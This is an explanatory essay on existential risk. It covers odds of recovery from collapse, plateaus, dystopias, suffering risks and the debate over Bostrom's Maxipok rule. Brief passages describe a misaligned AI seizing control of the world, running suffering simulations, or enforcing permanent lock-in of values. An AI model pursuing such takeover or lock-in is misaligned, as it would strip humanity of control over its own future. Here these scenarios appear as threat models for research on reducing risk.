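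The largest factor in this estimate is also one of the least certain. Rodriguez thinks institutions and values such as property rights and the scientific method would speed up recovery by a factor of 5 to 10, but she calls this very speculative. Without that factor, the second attempt could be anywhere from about half as fast as the first to nine times as fast, and the slowest recovery would take about 165,000 years.

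Rodriguez compared her estimates with the risk that a natural disaster would wipe people out before they had rebuilt. At a risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, she gives humanity a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering. Even a delay of 165,000 years would leave a chance of about 83 per cent. The result depends heavily on the annual risk. At 1 in 14,000, a figure that is almost certainly too high, the chance of completing a 33,000-year recovery would be below 10 per cent.

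Each of these percentages is the chance that something kills the survivors before they rebuild, assuming they will rebuild if they survive long enough. They therefore don't rule out an obstacle that stops rebuilding altogether.

Such an obstacle would have to stop every group in every region. General hostility to technology probably couldn't do this, because some groups would see the advantages of using it. Enforcing a worldwide ban would take advanced weapons and surveillance, which a collapsed society wouldn't have. Coal won't form again on any useful timescale, so running out of it would prevent survivors from industrializing as Britain did. They might still find another way, because forests regrow and rivers can still turn water wheels.

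A ruined climate is more worrying, but it would eventually recover, so it would cause a permanent collapse only if people died out first. If farming were impossible for 200,000 years, the annual natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 would add up to about a one in five chance of extinction. The true chance could be higher, because a small population of hunter-gatherers in a harsh climate would be more vulnerable than average.

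### Recurrent collapse

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sets three conditions for a cause that could keep civilisation in an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. It must affect every advanced civilisation, leave none with a realistic chance of overcoming it, and never be powerful enough to kill everyone. Bostrom concludes that the cycle would need a finely balanced mechanism, like a thermostat, to keep civilisation between a lower and an upper limit.

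Familiar causes of collapse don't fit these conditions well. A civilisation might avoid nuclear war, or a war might leave no survivors, and either would end the cycle. Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure and armies until the burden of the extra complexity outweighs its benefits. This could happen repeatedly, but a society that simplified itself in time would escape.

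Bostrom also thinks that even a cyclical pattern lasting many millennia would probably end eventually. Suppose each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of ending the pattern, whether through extinction, a stable civilisation or a transition to something posthuman. The chance of still being in it after *n* cycles is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 35 per cent after 10 cycles, 12 per cent after 20 and 0.5 per cent after 50. Fifty cycles of 10,000 years each would take 500,000 years, a tiny part of the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable.

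The calculation assumes that the chance of leaving stays the same. If it started at 10 per cent and halved with every cycle, the chance of never leaving would be about 81 per cent. Resource depletion might lower the chance in this way. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources for one recovery or a few, but is much less sure about many. Yet a civilisation with too few resources to escape the cycle might also have too few to keep recovering, and the cycle would then end in an unrecovered collapse.

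*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models repeated collapses using the share of civilisation's resources and knowledge that survives each one and the delay before rebuilding. People can prepare in advance to increase what survives and shorten the delay. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, for example, holds more than a million seed samples that could help survivors restart agriculture. If civilisation repeatedly lasts 2,000 years and then takes 3,000 to recover, it functions 40 per cent of the time. Halving the recovery time raises this to 57 per cent, but the collapses would continue unless people also dealt with their cause.

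### Plateaus

Technology could stop improving close to today's level, or only after a long period of further growth. Bostrom thought an early halt implausible, because the last few generations have seen exceptionally fast change and a sudden permanent stop would break several long trends. Writing in 2009, he calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the rate of the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. These trends are evidence against a plateau starting now, but much weaker evidence about what might happen later.

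A government that blocks progress could cause permanent stagnation. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement taking over the world and using surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion. He gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example of such a society. The regime would need enough technology to stay in power, and people able to maintain it, while preventing anyone from developing technology that could threaten its rule.

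Bostrom added that permanent stagnation might not require a world government. Many societies have gone long periods without progress, and some still struggle to build institutions that support growth. Historically, though, a stagnant society could learn from others or face competition from them. A permanent plateau would require the same conditions everywhere, or enough influence over the exceptions to stop them from progressing.

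Technical difficulty could also halt progress. Bostrom's 2002 list includes "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves so hard that people never complete it. Such a halt is a plateau only if better technology is possible but permanently out of reach, perhaps because nobody can find it or because developing it would take more resources than humanity can ever gather. If progress stops because people have reached the limits of what physics allows, they are technologically mature by definition, however modest their technology looks.

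A shrinking population is another possible cause of stagnation. *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2023) cites a result by the economist Charles Jones that growth stops in standard economic models if the population keeps declining. In these models, new ideas come from people, so a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer ideas. AI systems that do research could weaken this link, as long as people can keep them running.

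Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper* that birth rates now normal in much of the world would make the population fall faster and further than most people realise. They worry about losing a complex global economy and about becoming few enough to be vulnerable to extinction. An overview of the finished chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, describes birth rates below replacement worldwide as the most likely future. Karpf replies in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that they too readily dismiss the possibility that later generations will want different things. This is a strong objection to treating depopulation as a permanent plateau, because the decline would have to continue for many generations and people could reverse it at any time before their numbers became too small.

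### How likely is permanent stagnation?

In 2002, Bostrom judged crunches, the nearest equivalent of permanent stagnation in his earlier scheme, to be much less probable than bangs, or sudden extinction. He thought crunches shouldn't dominate people's thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially. His 2009 remark that a permanent collapse is hard to imagine also suggests that he thought such an outcome unlikely.

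Later estimates for collapse are mostly optimistic too. *Civilisation resilience*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that humanity would be about 90 to 97 per cent likely to recover from a nuclear winter that killed between 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. However, the same organisation's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that very few people have spent serious time on the question. Rodriguez described her 2022 text as an incomplete draft, parts of which were likely to be substantially wrong.

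These odds apply only if a collapse happens. The overall risk of an unrecovered collapse is the chance of a collapse multiplied by the chance of never recovering from it. If the chance of a global collapse this century were 5 per cent and the chance of never recovering from it were 10 per cent, the overall risk would be 0.5 per cent.

*Irrecoverable collapse* argues that such a collapse may still be more likely than extinction, because asteroids, pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear war that killed more than a tenth of humanity was about 54 times as likely as one that caused extinction. Permanent collapse from nuclear war would therefore be more likely than extinction if it followed more than about one in 54 of those wars. That is a small fraction, but many of the wars would kill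 far fewer than 90 per cent of people and might not cause a global collapse at all. The comparison casts doubt on Bostrom's confident ranking for nuclear war but is not enough to reverse it.

None of these estimates covers plateaus, which could begin without anyone dying.

### Is stagnation bad in itself?

Some forms of stagnation would be bad for the people living through them. If a collapsed society lost modern medicine and sanitation, for example, many more children would die. One can object to that without comparing it with any greater future. A comfortable plateau, however, would be a catastrophe mainly because something much better would never happen.

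Even whether losing civilisation would be harmful is open to dispute. Torres gives the example of an anarcho-primitivist, who would welcome a return to hunting and gathering. This view has some historical support. Rodriguez mentions James C. Scott's argument that early agricultural civilisations gave most people shorter and worse lives than they had before. But this argument compares hunting and gathering with early farming, not with modern life. Life expectancy was about 35 in 1800 and is now above 70. People could keep some of that improvement after a collapse, because much of it came from simple measures such as toilets and handwashing. The collapse itself, however, might kill billions. Bostrom called a recoverable collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but allowed that perhaps people should regard both it and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

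Stagnation could also be dangerous because it prolongs other risks. Kuruc attributes to MacAskill the worry that humanity might get stuck at a level of technology high enough to destroy it but too low to protect it. If the risk of extinction at that level were 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk over 500 years would be about 39 per cent. This gives people who don't care about reaching technological maturity a reason to avoid dangerous plateaus, but not safe ones.

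Whether a safe and pleasant plateau is a catastrophe depends on how much weight one gives to futures that humanity might never have reached. A plateau could preserve all 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth in Bostrom's estimate. Suppose that without the plateau, humanity would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling space and creating 10<sup>20</sup> good lives, and would otherwise have had the same 10<sup>16</sup>. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, the expected total without the plateau is about 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>, and the plateau eliminates about 91 per cent of it. That is just above the 90 per cent threshold that Greaves suggests, even though 999 times out of 1,000 the plateau would have made no difference to the number of people who ever lived. Someone who doesn't think that creating more happy people makes the world better might not consider the plateau a catastrophe.

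## Survival with most value lost

A civilisation can survive, reach technological maturity and still achieve very little of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned AI system that takes control of the world but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity survives but an AI system runs the world according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless.

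### Flawed realisation

Bostrom's class of flawed realisation covers only irreparable losses of value. It would exclude a mature civilisation that wasted its first thousand years and then did better.

His main example of unconsummated realisation is a world where machines have replaced biological minds but have no conscious experience. The machines might be immensely rich and run laboratories and governments across many solar systems, but nobody would be there to enjoy any of it. The EA Forum entry on dystopias describes how people could bring this about unintentionally. If computers can't support consciousness, people might do so by handing more and more work to AI agents or to digital copies of human minds. Even if computers can support it, competition might favour systems that lack it. An outside observer might notice nothing wrong, and the machines might insist that they were conscious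 and that their lives were worth living.

On many theories, well-being requires consciousness, so nothing could go well or badly for anyone in a world without it. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might not call such a world a catastrophe, because it would contain no suffering.

Bostrom also includes less extreme versions. A future might contain much less consciousness than it could have, or plenty of consciousness but of poor quality, or vast numbers of happy minds but lack something else important. Suppose everyone has a pleasant life but could have been a hundred times happier with the same resources. If value is proportional to happiness, this future has lost 99 per cent of the possible value.

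To illustrate ephemeral realisation, in which a good start is bound to decay, Bostrom imagines a humanity that splits into rival factions after missing its last good chance to set up a common authority. The factions might fight wars, or use up enormous resources racing one another into space. Competition might also wear away their values. Bostrom doubts that the wars would continue for ever, because a treaty or a conquest would probably end them. The race is a clearer case of permanent loss, because nobody can recover the energy it uses up.

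### Ruin after a good start

Bostrom included subsequent ruination, where the decline is avoidable, mainly for completeness, and thought that people could ignore it for practical purposes. In his view, people today can affect what happens after technological maturity only by making sure that humanity gets there and starts with the best possible prospects, which means avoiding the other three classes.

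Bostrom also thought that ruin after a good start might be very unlikely. A civilisation spread over many planets could survive the loss of any one of them. It would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help it foresee trouble. He suggested that the main remaining danger might be hostile aliens. A civilisation that relied on AI systems might also decline if the systems' values changed.

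The class still affects estimates of how much is at stake today. Suppose a good start is worth 100 if it lasts, but the civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing before it has achieved much. The expected value of a good start is then about 80. Reducing the present risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore gains about 0.8 rather than 1.

Bostrom's exception for giving humanity a good start can cover dangers that arise long after maturity. Suppose a constitution written before maturity raises the chance of a ruinous civil war a million years later from 1 to 10 per cent. If the war happened, it would count as subsequent ruination, because it was never inevitable. Yet people could have made it less likely by writing a better constitution. Bostrom's argument therefore gives people a reason to ignore only those later dangers that the starting conditions don't affect.

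### Dystopias that people hate, impose or choose

Ord divides dystopias into undesired, enforced and desired ones, based on what keeps them going, whereas Bostrom's categories are based on how advanced a world's technology is.

An undesired dystopia can persist because what is best for each person may be worst for everyone together, as when people exhaust a shared resource they would all prefer to preserve. The EA Forum entry takes an extreme example from the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines a society where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys it to stay alive. A single well-organised refusal could end it, so it would be an existential catastrophe only if something permanently prevented people from coordinating.

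In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the best-known fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real one on a local scale. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord describes a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and forces people into extremely constrained lives. He thinks present trends wouldn't have to change much to make this possible, though it may sound technologically impossible for now.

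Convergence Analysis quotes examples of desired dystopias from Ord, including worlds that permanently adopt a single fundamentalist religion and worlds that never recognise some major form of harm and so continue it. The world of unconscious machines could also begin as a desired dystopia if people welcomed each step towards it. In a desired dystopia, a regime may have no resistance to suppress. However, people who want their world can change their minds, so the dystopia is unrecoverable only if something stops them from learning what is wrong or from acting on it.

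Bostrom's reliable genie, which grants wishes exactly as people intend them, shows how a future that everyone chose could still be a catastrophe. Suppose everyone on Earth votes to ask it for lasting peace and comfort, with the moral beliefs of the day fixed for ever. If those beliefs permit some enormous wrong, as past beliefs permitted slavery, the genie will make the wrong permanent. Nobody has deceived or forced the voters, but they have made an irreversible decision before they understood enough to make it well.

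A future that everyone alive today wants could still be a catastrophe, because their agreement leaves out people who haven't been born yet, as well as animals and any artificial minds that the new world might exploit. The objection that nobody could call such a future a catastrophe is most convincing if a good life consists in getting what one wants, but even on that view, the wants of those left out matter too.

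Whether a world counts as a dystopia can depend on the moral theory used to judge it. The EA Forum entry describes a world where everyone permanently enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted with this. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia, because a world designed to produce the best possible experiences would contain enormously more happiness.

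### Risks of astronomical suffering

Some futures would have negative value. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one where a bad outcome would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They note that Bostrom's 2013 chart allows for harms of "hellish" severity, worse than crushing ones, but gives no examples of them. They would add a "global hellscape", which is to extinction as prolonged torture is to death.

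The number of victims could be very large if humanity settles space. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a billion of these suffered terribly, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> victims. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a newer definition of s-risks, which requires the suffering to be significant on a cosmic scale. This definition compares the suffering with the amount expected in the future, not with the amount in Earth's past, so 10<sup>16</sup> victims might not be enough to qualify.

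DiGiovanni distinguishes three ways in which such suffering could arise:

- Incidental suffering is a side effect of some other project. A civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolution, or spread wildlife to other planets, without considering what the creatures would feel.
- Agential suffering is deliberate harm, for example by a cruel ruler with powerful technology.
- Natural suffering happens without anyone causing it, as much of the suffering of wild animals does now. It continues because nobody makes it a priority to prevent it.

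The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017) argues that malice would explain only a tiny part of the danger. The first conscious AI systems might be unable to communicate, so people could make them suffer without noticing. An AI with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making paperclips, might run simulations of conscious beings to get useful results. Rivals might harm each other's people as a bargaining tactic, even if none of them wanted anyone to suffer.

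Writers disagree about whether suffering risks belong among existential risks. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, note that some broader definitions of existential risk include them. The Foundational Research Institute introduces them as a subclass of existential risks, but mentions a universe that is a quarter suffering and the rest happy as a possible exception.

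Whether the exception holds depends on how much suffering counts against happiness. Suppose a universe full of happiness is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and people could otherwise have expected the full 1. If suffering and happiness of equal intensity cancel out, the mixed universe is worth

0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5

If suffering counts as much as happiness, half the value is lost. That does not exceed either threshold Greaves considers reasonable, 50 or 90 per cent, so the outcome is a flawed success. If suffering counts three times as much, the value is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, and the outcome is an existential catastrophe as bad as extinction. If it counts ten times as much, the value is 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75, which is far worse than extinction.

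Sotala and Gloor define three kinds of suffering outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers so much that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, at some point in time, more people have predominantly unhappy lives than predominantly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

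The first two need not be existential, because the suffering might end or a much larger amount of happiness might outweigh it. Sotala and Gloor write that a classical utilitarian might even accept them in exchange for a very good future, but would want to avoid the third under all circumstances. Their claim about the third follows if every life counts as plus or minus one, as in their simplified calculation. If the happy lives were much better than the unhappy ones were bad, the total could still be positive.

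Even the third kind of outcome isn't always a permanent loss in Greaves's sense. In her example of the sadist, unhappy lives could outnumber happy ones over the whole future, but humanity recovers completely once the torture ends.

| Future | Astronomical suffering? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent tyranny keeps huge populations in misery | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system kills everyone, then simulates vast numbers of suffering minds | Yes | Yes |
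| Humanity dies out painlessly and leaves no successors | No | Yes, on the standard definitions |
| Unconscious machines replace everyone | No | Yes, if value requires consciousness |
| A quarter of the universe suffers and the rest is happy | Yes | Depends on how much suffering counts |
| An enormous but brief period of torture, followed by full recovery | Yes | No, if the loss must be permanent |

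The two categories also call for different kinds of work. Shelters that help people survive a pandemic might prevent extinction, but the Foundational Research Institute thinks they would do little to change what happens to the survivors' descendants. An AI system that reliably shut itself down after 1,000 years might kill everyone first, but it would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that. The institute considers suffering risks not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely than human extinction, but still considers them a priority under several moral views because they are so severe and so few people work on them.

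### Are smaller losses less important?

Convergence Analysis calls permanent losses that are too small to count as existential catastrophes "non-existential trajectory changes", but adds that they may still be important. They could also add up. If each of a series of decisions permanently removed 5 per cent of the remaining value, more than half would be gone after 14 decisions and more than 90 per cent after 45, although no single decision would be an existential catastrophe.

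Bostrom's best-known practical rule, "Maxipok", does not account for losses of this size. Bostrom proposes, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, argues against this rule. The paper accepts that the long-term future matters most, but holds that some ways of improving it have little to do with preventing existential catastrophes.

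To show this, the paper divides the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) × K<sub>0</sub> + P<sub>1</sub> × (K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>0</sub>)

where:

- P<sub>0</sub> is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and P<sub>1</sub> is the probability with it.
- K<sub>0</sub> is the expected value of the future without the action, assuming that no existential catastrophe happens, and K<sub>1</sub> is the same value with the action.
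- A future after an existential catastrophe has a value of 0.

The first part, (P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) × K<sub>0</sub>, is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and it is the only part that counts under Maxipok. The second part is the gain or loss from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

The two parts conflict in the paper's case of a strong world government. Advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone, and the risk that one of them will do so this century is 1 per cent. A world government would reduce the risk to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every future time. If the value of the future without the government is 1, the calculation is

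(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The government therefore reduces expected value by 4 per cent of what the future would be worth if humanity survived without it. Under maxipok it is still the right choice, because it eliminates the only existential risk in the example. At an extinction risk of 5 per cent, the two options would have equal expected value, and at any higher risk the government would have the higher expected value.

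The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the result depends on the 5 per cent loss lasting as long as civilisation does. If authoritarian control lasted for only a tenth of the future, and every period were equally valuable, the loss would be 0.5 per cent and the government would be worth having.

### Are most futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, an idea that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls "Dichotomy". In its strict form, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and nothing people do can move the future anywhere else. If that were true, the world government in the example couldn't make the future 5 per cent worse, and the best actions would be those that made the high cluster more likely.

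Bostrom expects two clusters because he thinks civilisations that are good enough may improve until they are close to the best possible. The paper compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent.

An immortal dictator would be an obvious exception, since they might discover what is morally best and not care, or avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. There is an economic argument that such people would be rare. Spending on oneself brings less and less satisfaction, while the returns on moral spending may not diminish, so very rich people with even a slight concern for morality would spend almost everything on moral causes. But this assumes that their moral views are right. They might use whole galaxies to build temples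 to their god. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to own more stars than anyone else.

Another argument for two clusters is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, with great freedom, almost no suffering and a restored natural world. Few people would give this up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If value levels off near this utopia, many kinds of surviving civilisation might come close to the maximum.

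The limit would have to fall within a narrow range, because if it were too low, today's world would already be near it and the future could add little, and if it were too high, many surviving civilisations would fall well short. A similar limit on badness is also hard to believe in, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. The paper counts about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems that humanity could reach. If goodness were limited to roughly what one solar system could provide and badness had no limit, the worst future could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best one was good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so these assumptions would be a strange basis for a rule about preventing extinction.

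Possible futures might instead fall into two clusters of value because the best use of resources is vastly better than almost everything else. Suppose one kind of experience produces at least a thousand times as much value per unit of energy as nearly any other likely use. The future of a civilisation devoted to producing that experience would be so valuable that almost all other futures would be close to worthless by comparison.

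Nobody knows whether value works like this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and more than half the respondents in one survey said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people would probably also choose ten years as good as the best moments of their lives over a gamble with a one in a thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a neutral life otherwise. But human preferences may be a poor guide to what very different minds could feel, and the paper takes no position on the question.

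Its most convincing objection applies even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest. Different groups might control different parts of space. If the groups that put their resources to the best use held 30 per cent of all resources, the future would have about 30 per cent of the possible value. Increasing their share slightly would improve the future without preventing any existential catastrophe. The objection is weaker if value has a low upper limit, because a small share might then be enough to reach it. But the other groups might still cause great suffering.

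The paper also appeals to uncertainty. Someone who thinks futures are equally likely to fall into two clusters or to be spread evenly should expect many intermediate futures overall. One reply is that much more might be at stake if there are two clusters, so people should act as if there were. The paper answers that this gives too much weight to extreme theories. If higher stakes alone let a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better dominate people's decisions, a theory on which they are a hundred thousand times better should dominate even more, and so on without end.

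### Can smaller changes last?

Maxipok could also be right if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. Wars, dictatorships and changes in values might seem enormous at the time but make no difference after a million years. If temporary losses are negligible, the loss in the world-government case would outweigh the reduction in extinction risk only if it had a more than 20 per cent chance of being permanent.

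*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this reasoning proves too much. If the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, the effects of dictatorships do too, and the right rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. That rule wouldn't favour work on AI alignment, because a misaligned AI system that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation that humans had started.

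The paper argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check their goals against stored originals. Groups that settle other star systems might also keep them permanently, since the distances would favour defenders. Even a dictatorship that was initially secure for only ten years could lead to lock-in. The ruler might use those years to gain another twenty, and during that time acquire AI that made the regime permanent.

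If so, people could improve the future by delaying permanent decisions or by making them better. The paper suggests a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, regular votes on whether to renew major treaties, and sharing power over advanced AI among several countries and companies. It also proposes focusing on "grand challenges" rather than only on existential risk, and defines them as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The choice about world government would easily qualify.

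### The case for a yes-or-no category

The best defence of the category is practical. Nearly everyone can see that a permanent global tyranny would be a disaster, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular constitution or treaty would make the far future 5 per cent better or worse. In the world-government case, the loss is known exactly because the example stipulates it. If people instead thought the government equally likely to raise or lower the value of the future by 5 per cent, the two possibilities would cancel out. The expected gain would then be the full 1 per cent from preventing extinction, and Maxipok would give the right answer.

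People with different values are also more likely to cooperate on preventing near-total losses. Someone who values cultural diversity and someone who values order may disagree about whether a 5 per cent change is a gain or a loss, yet both have reason to prevent extinction. People who give most weight to suffering may not think extinction is the worse outcome. Still, more people would probably agree on preventing it than on any ranking of the intermediate futures.

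This defends Maxipok only as a rule of thumb for when people can't predict a decision's smaller effects. Once they have good evidence that a decision will cause a permanent partial loss, they have no reason to ignore that loss. The category of existential catastrophe doesn't depend on Maxipok. People can reserve the term for losing nearly everything and still decide, as in the world-government case, that a small risk of such a catastrophe is worth accepting to avoid a certain but smaller loss.

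## Sorting by cause and by course

To prevent extinction or a permanent dystopia, people need to know what could cause it and when they could still intervene. Sorting catastrophes by outcome doesn't provide this information, so some schemes sort them by cause, and others by course, meaning how a catastrophe starts, spreads and becomes permanent.

### Natural, human-made and unknown sources

The simplest way to classify existential risks is by their source. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarises Ord's list of sources as natural risks (such as asteroids and supervolcanoes), nuclear weapons, biological risks, environmental damage, unaligned AI, and future risks not yet identified.

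Separating natural from human-made sources helps people estimate the probability of each risk. The long survival of the genus *Homo* is evidence that natural risks are small, but it isn't evidence about the risk from weapons invented in the last century. Unknown risks have no mechanism to study, so people can only set aside some probability for them and keep looking for new dangers.

The boundaries between causes are not always clear. Biological risks include both natural and engineered pandemics. An asteroid is natural, but if people could have deflected it and didn't, its impact is partly a human failure. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that any explanation of a natural catastrophe has to include why prevention failed.

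Lists of AI risks usually subdivide the human-made category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several, including one that distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from how AI changes its surroundings, for example by making rival states less secure, and can arise even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Another scheme sorts risks by whether an AI system becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and whether the cause is internal or external.

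### Systems, spread and failed safeguards

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, ask three questions about any disaster that could kill a large part of humanity:

- Which critical system does it disrupt? Critical systems range from the climate and the human body to food supply and health care.
- How does the damage spread worldwide? Wind can carry dust, and aircraft can carry infected passengers. Viruses, computer worms and even ideas can spread by being copied.
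- Why did people fail to prevent or limit it? Individuals may misjudge the risk, institutions may have bad incentives, and international monitoring may be weak.

An asteroid impact, for example, could become a global catastrophe if people could not deflect the asteroid, the dust spread around the world, and the food system failed without sunlight. The Fukushima nuclear accident is a smaller example for the third question. A tsunami triggered the accident, but the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

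The main use of the scheme is to find measures that help against several dangers. Avin and colleagues compared eight scenarios and noticed that asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, so they may deserve more attention than they would seem to if we studied only one of these dangers. Their priority also depends on how probable the disasters are and on the cost and effectiveness of the methods.

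The third question makes the scheme much more detailed. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected to monitor animal diseases might spread the same way as one that starts with a laboratory accident, but preventing them requires different safeguards. Avin and colleagues found it too difficult to produce a full table of all three dimensions, and suggested that experts from many fields build one together.

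### Three defences against extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask more narrowly how a disaster could kill everyone. It would have to get past three defences: prevention, which stops catastrophes from starting; response, which stops them from becoming global; and resilience, which keeps humanity alive after a global catastrophe. They therefore classify each risk by how it starts (origin), how it becomes global (scaling) and how it kills everyone who is left (endgame).

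Apart from natural risks, the origin depends on how many people cause the harm and whether they foresee or intend it.

| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm unforeseen | Unseen risk: a new technology behaves unexpectedly | Latent risk: a common practice does delayed damage, as asbestos did |
| Harm foreseen but not intended | Accident risk: a pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Commons risk: countries fail to limit emissions together |
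| Harm intended | Malicious risk: terrorists release a virus | Conflict risk: countries go to war |

Risks fall into three classes by how they scale. A large risk is global almost from the start, like a big asteroid impact. A leverage risk grows enormously in one or a few steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows through many smaller steps, like an epidemic.

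In the endgame, a catastrophe can reach everyone directly because it is everywhere (a ubiquity risk), because people carry it with them (a vector risk), or because someone or something deliberately pursues them (an agency risk). It can also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment (a habitat risk) or by destroying an ability humanity needs to survive in the long term (a capability risk).

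Two nuclear wars can belong to different classes. If a false alarm leads to a nuclear winter that kills everyone, the origin is an accident and the endgame is a habitat risk. If a conventional war escalates to nuclear war, and the survivors never rebuild and a later disaster kills them, the origin is a conflict and the endgame is a capability risk. More reliable warning systems would help prevent the first war but might not help prevent the second.

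The probability that a particular risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e

where:

- c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe.
- g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, if it happens.
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction, if it gets that far.

Suppose c is 20 per cent, g is 10 per cent and e is 1 per cent. The probability of extinction is then 0.02 per cent, and halving any of the three factors halves it. Reducing c by one percentage point lowers it by a twentieth, while reducing e by one percentage point eliminates the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing proportional reductions. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100 per cent and hard to reduce, so money is better spent on deflection and food security. For most other risks, a large enough budget should cover all three defences, because the cheapest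 improvements to any one of them run out.

The calculation leaves out interactions between the defences. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. The scheme covers only extinction, so it has no endgame class for a permanent world dictatorship under which humanity survives.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, have no quarrel with Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid. They object that researchers pay too much attention to spectacular events that could cause those outcomes directly. They write existential risk as

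hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the way the two come into contact. For example, an earthquake is a hazard, badly constructed buildings are vulnerable to it, and building them in an earthquake zone exposes them. The formula shows how the parts depend on one another, but Liu and colleagues don't assign numbers to them.

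They argue that the hazard doesn't have to be existential by itself. A fairly small shock might start a collapse if the systems people depend on were already fragile enough. They sort vulnerabilities, and exposures in a similar way, by how people come to have them:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food and water.
- Passive ones come from failing to act, such as having no defence against asteroids.
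- Active ones are side effects of what people do, such as growing the same few staple crops worldwide.
- Intentional ones serve a purpose. A country might keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning because it thinks this deters attack, although it makes an accidental war more likely.

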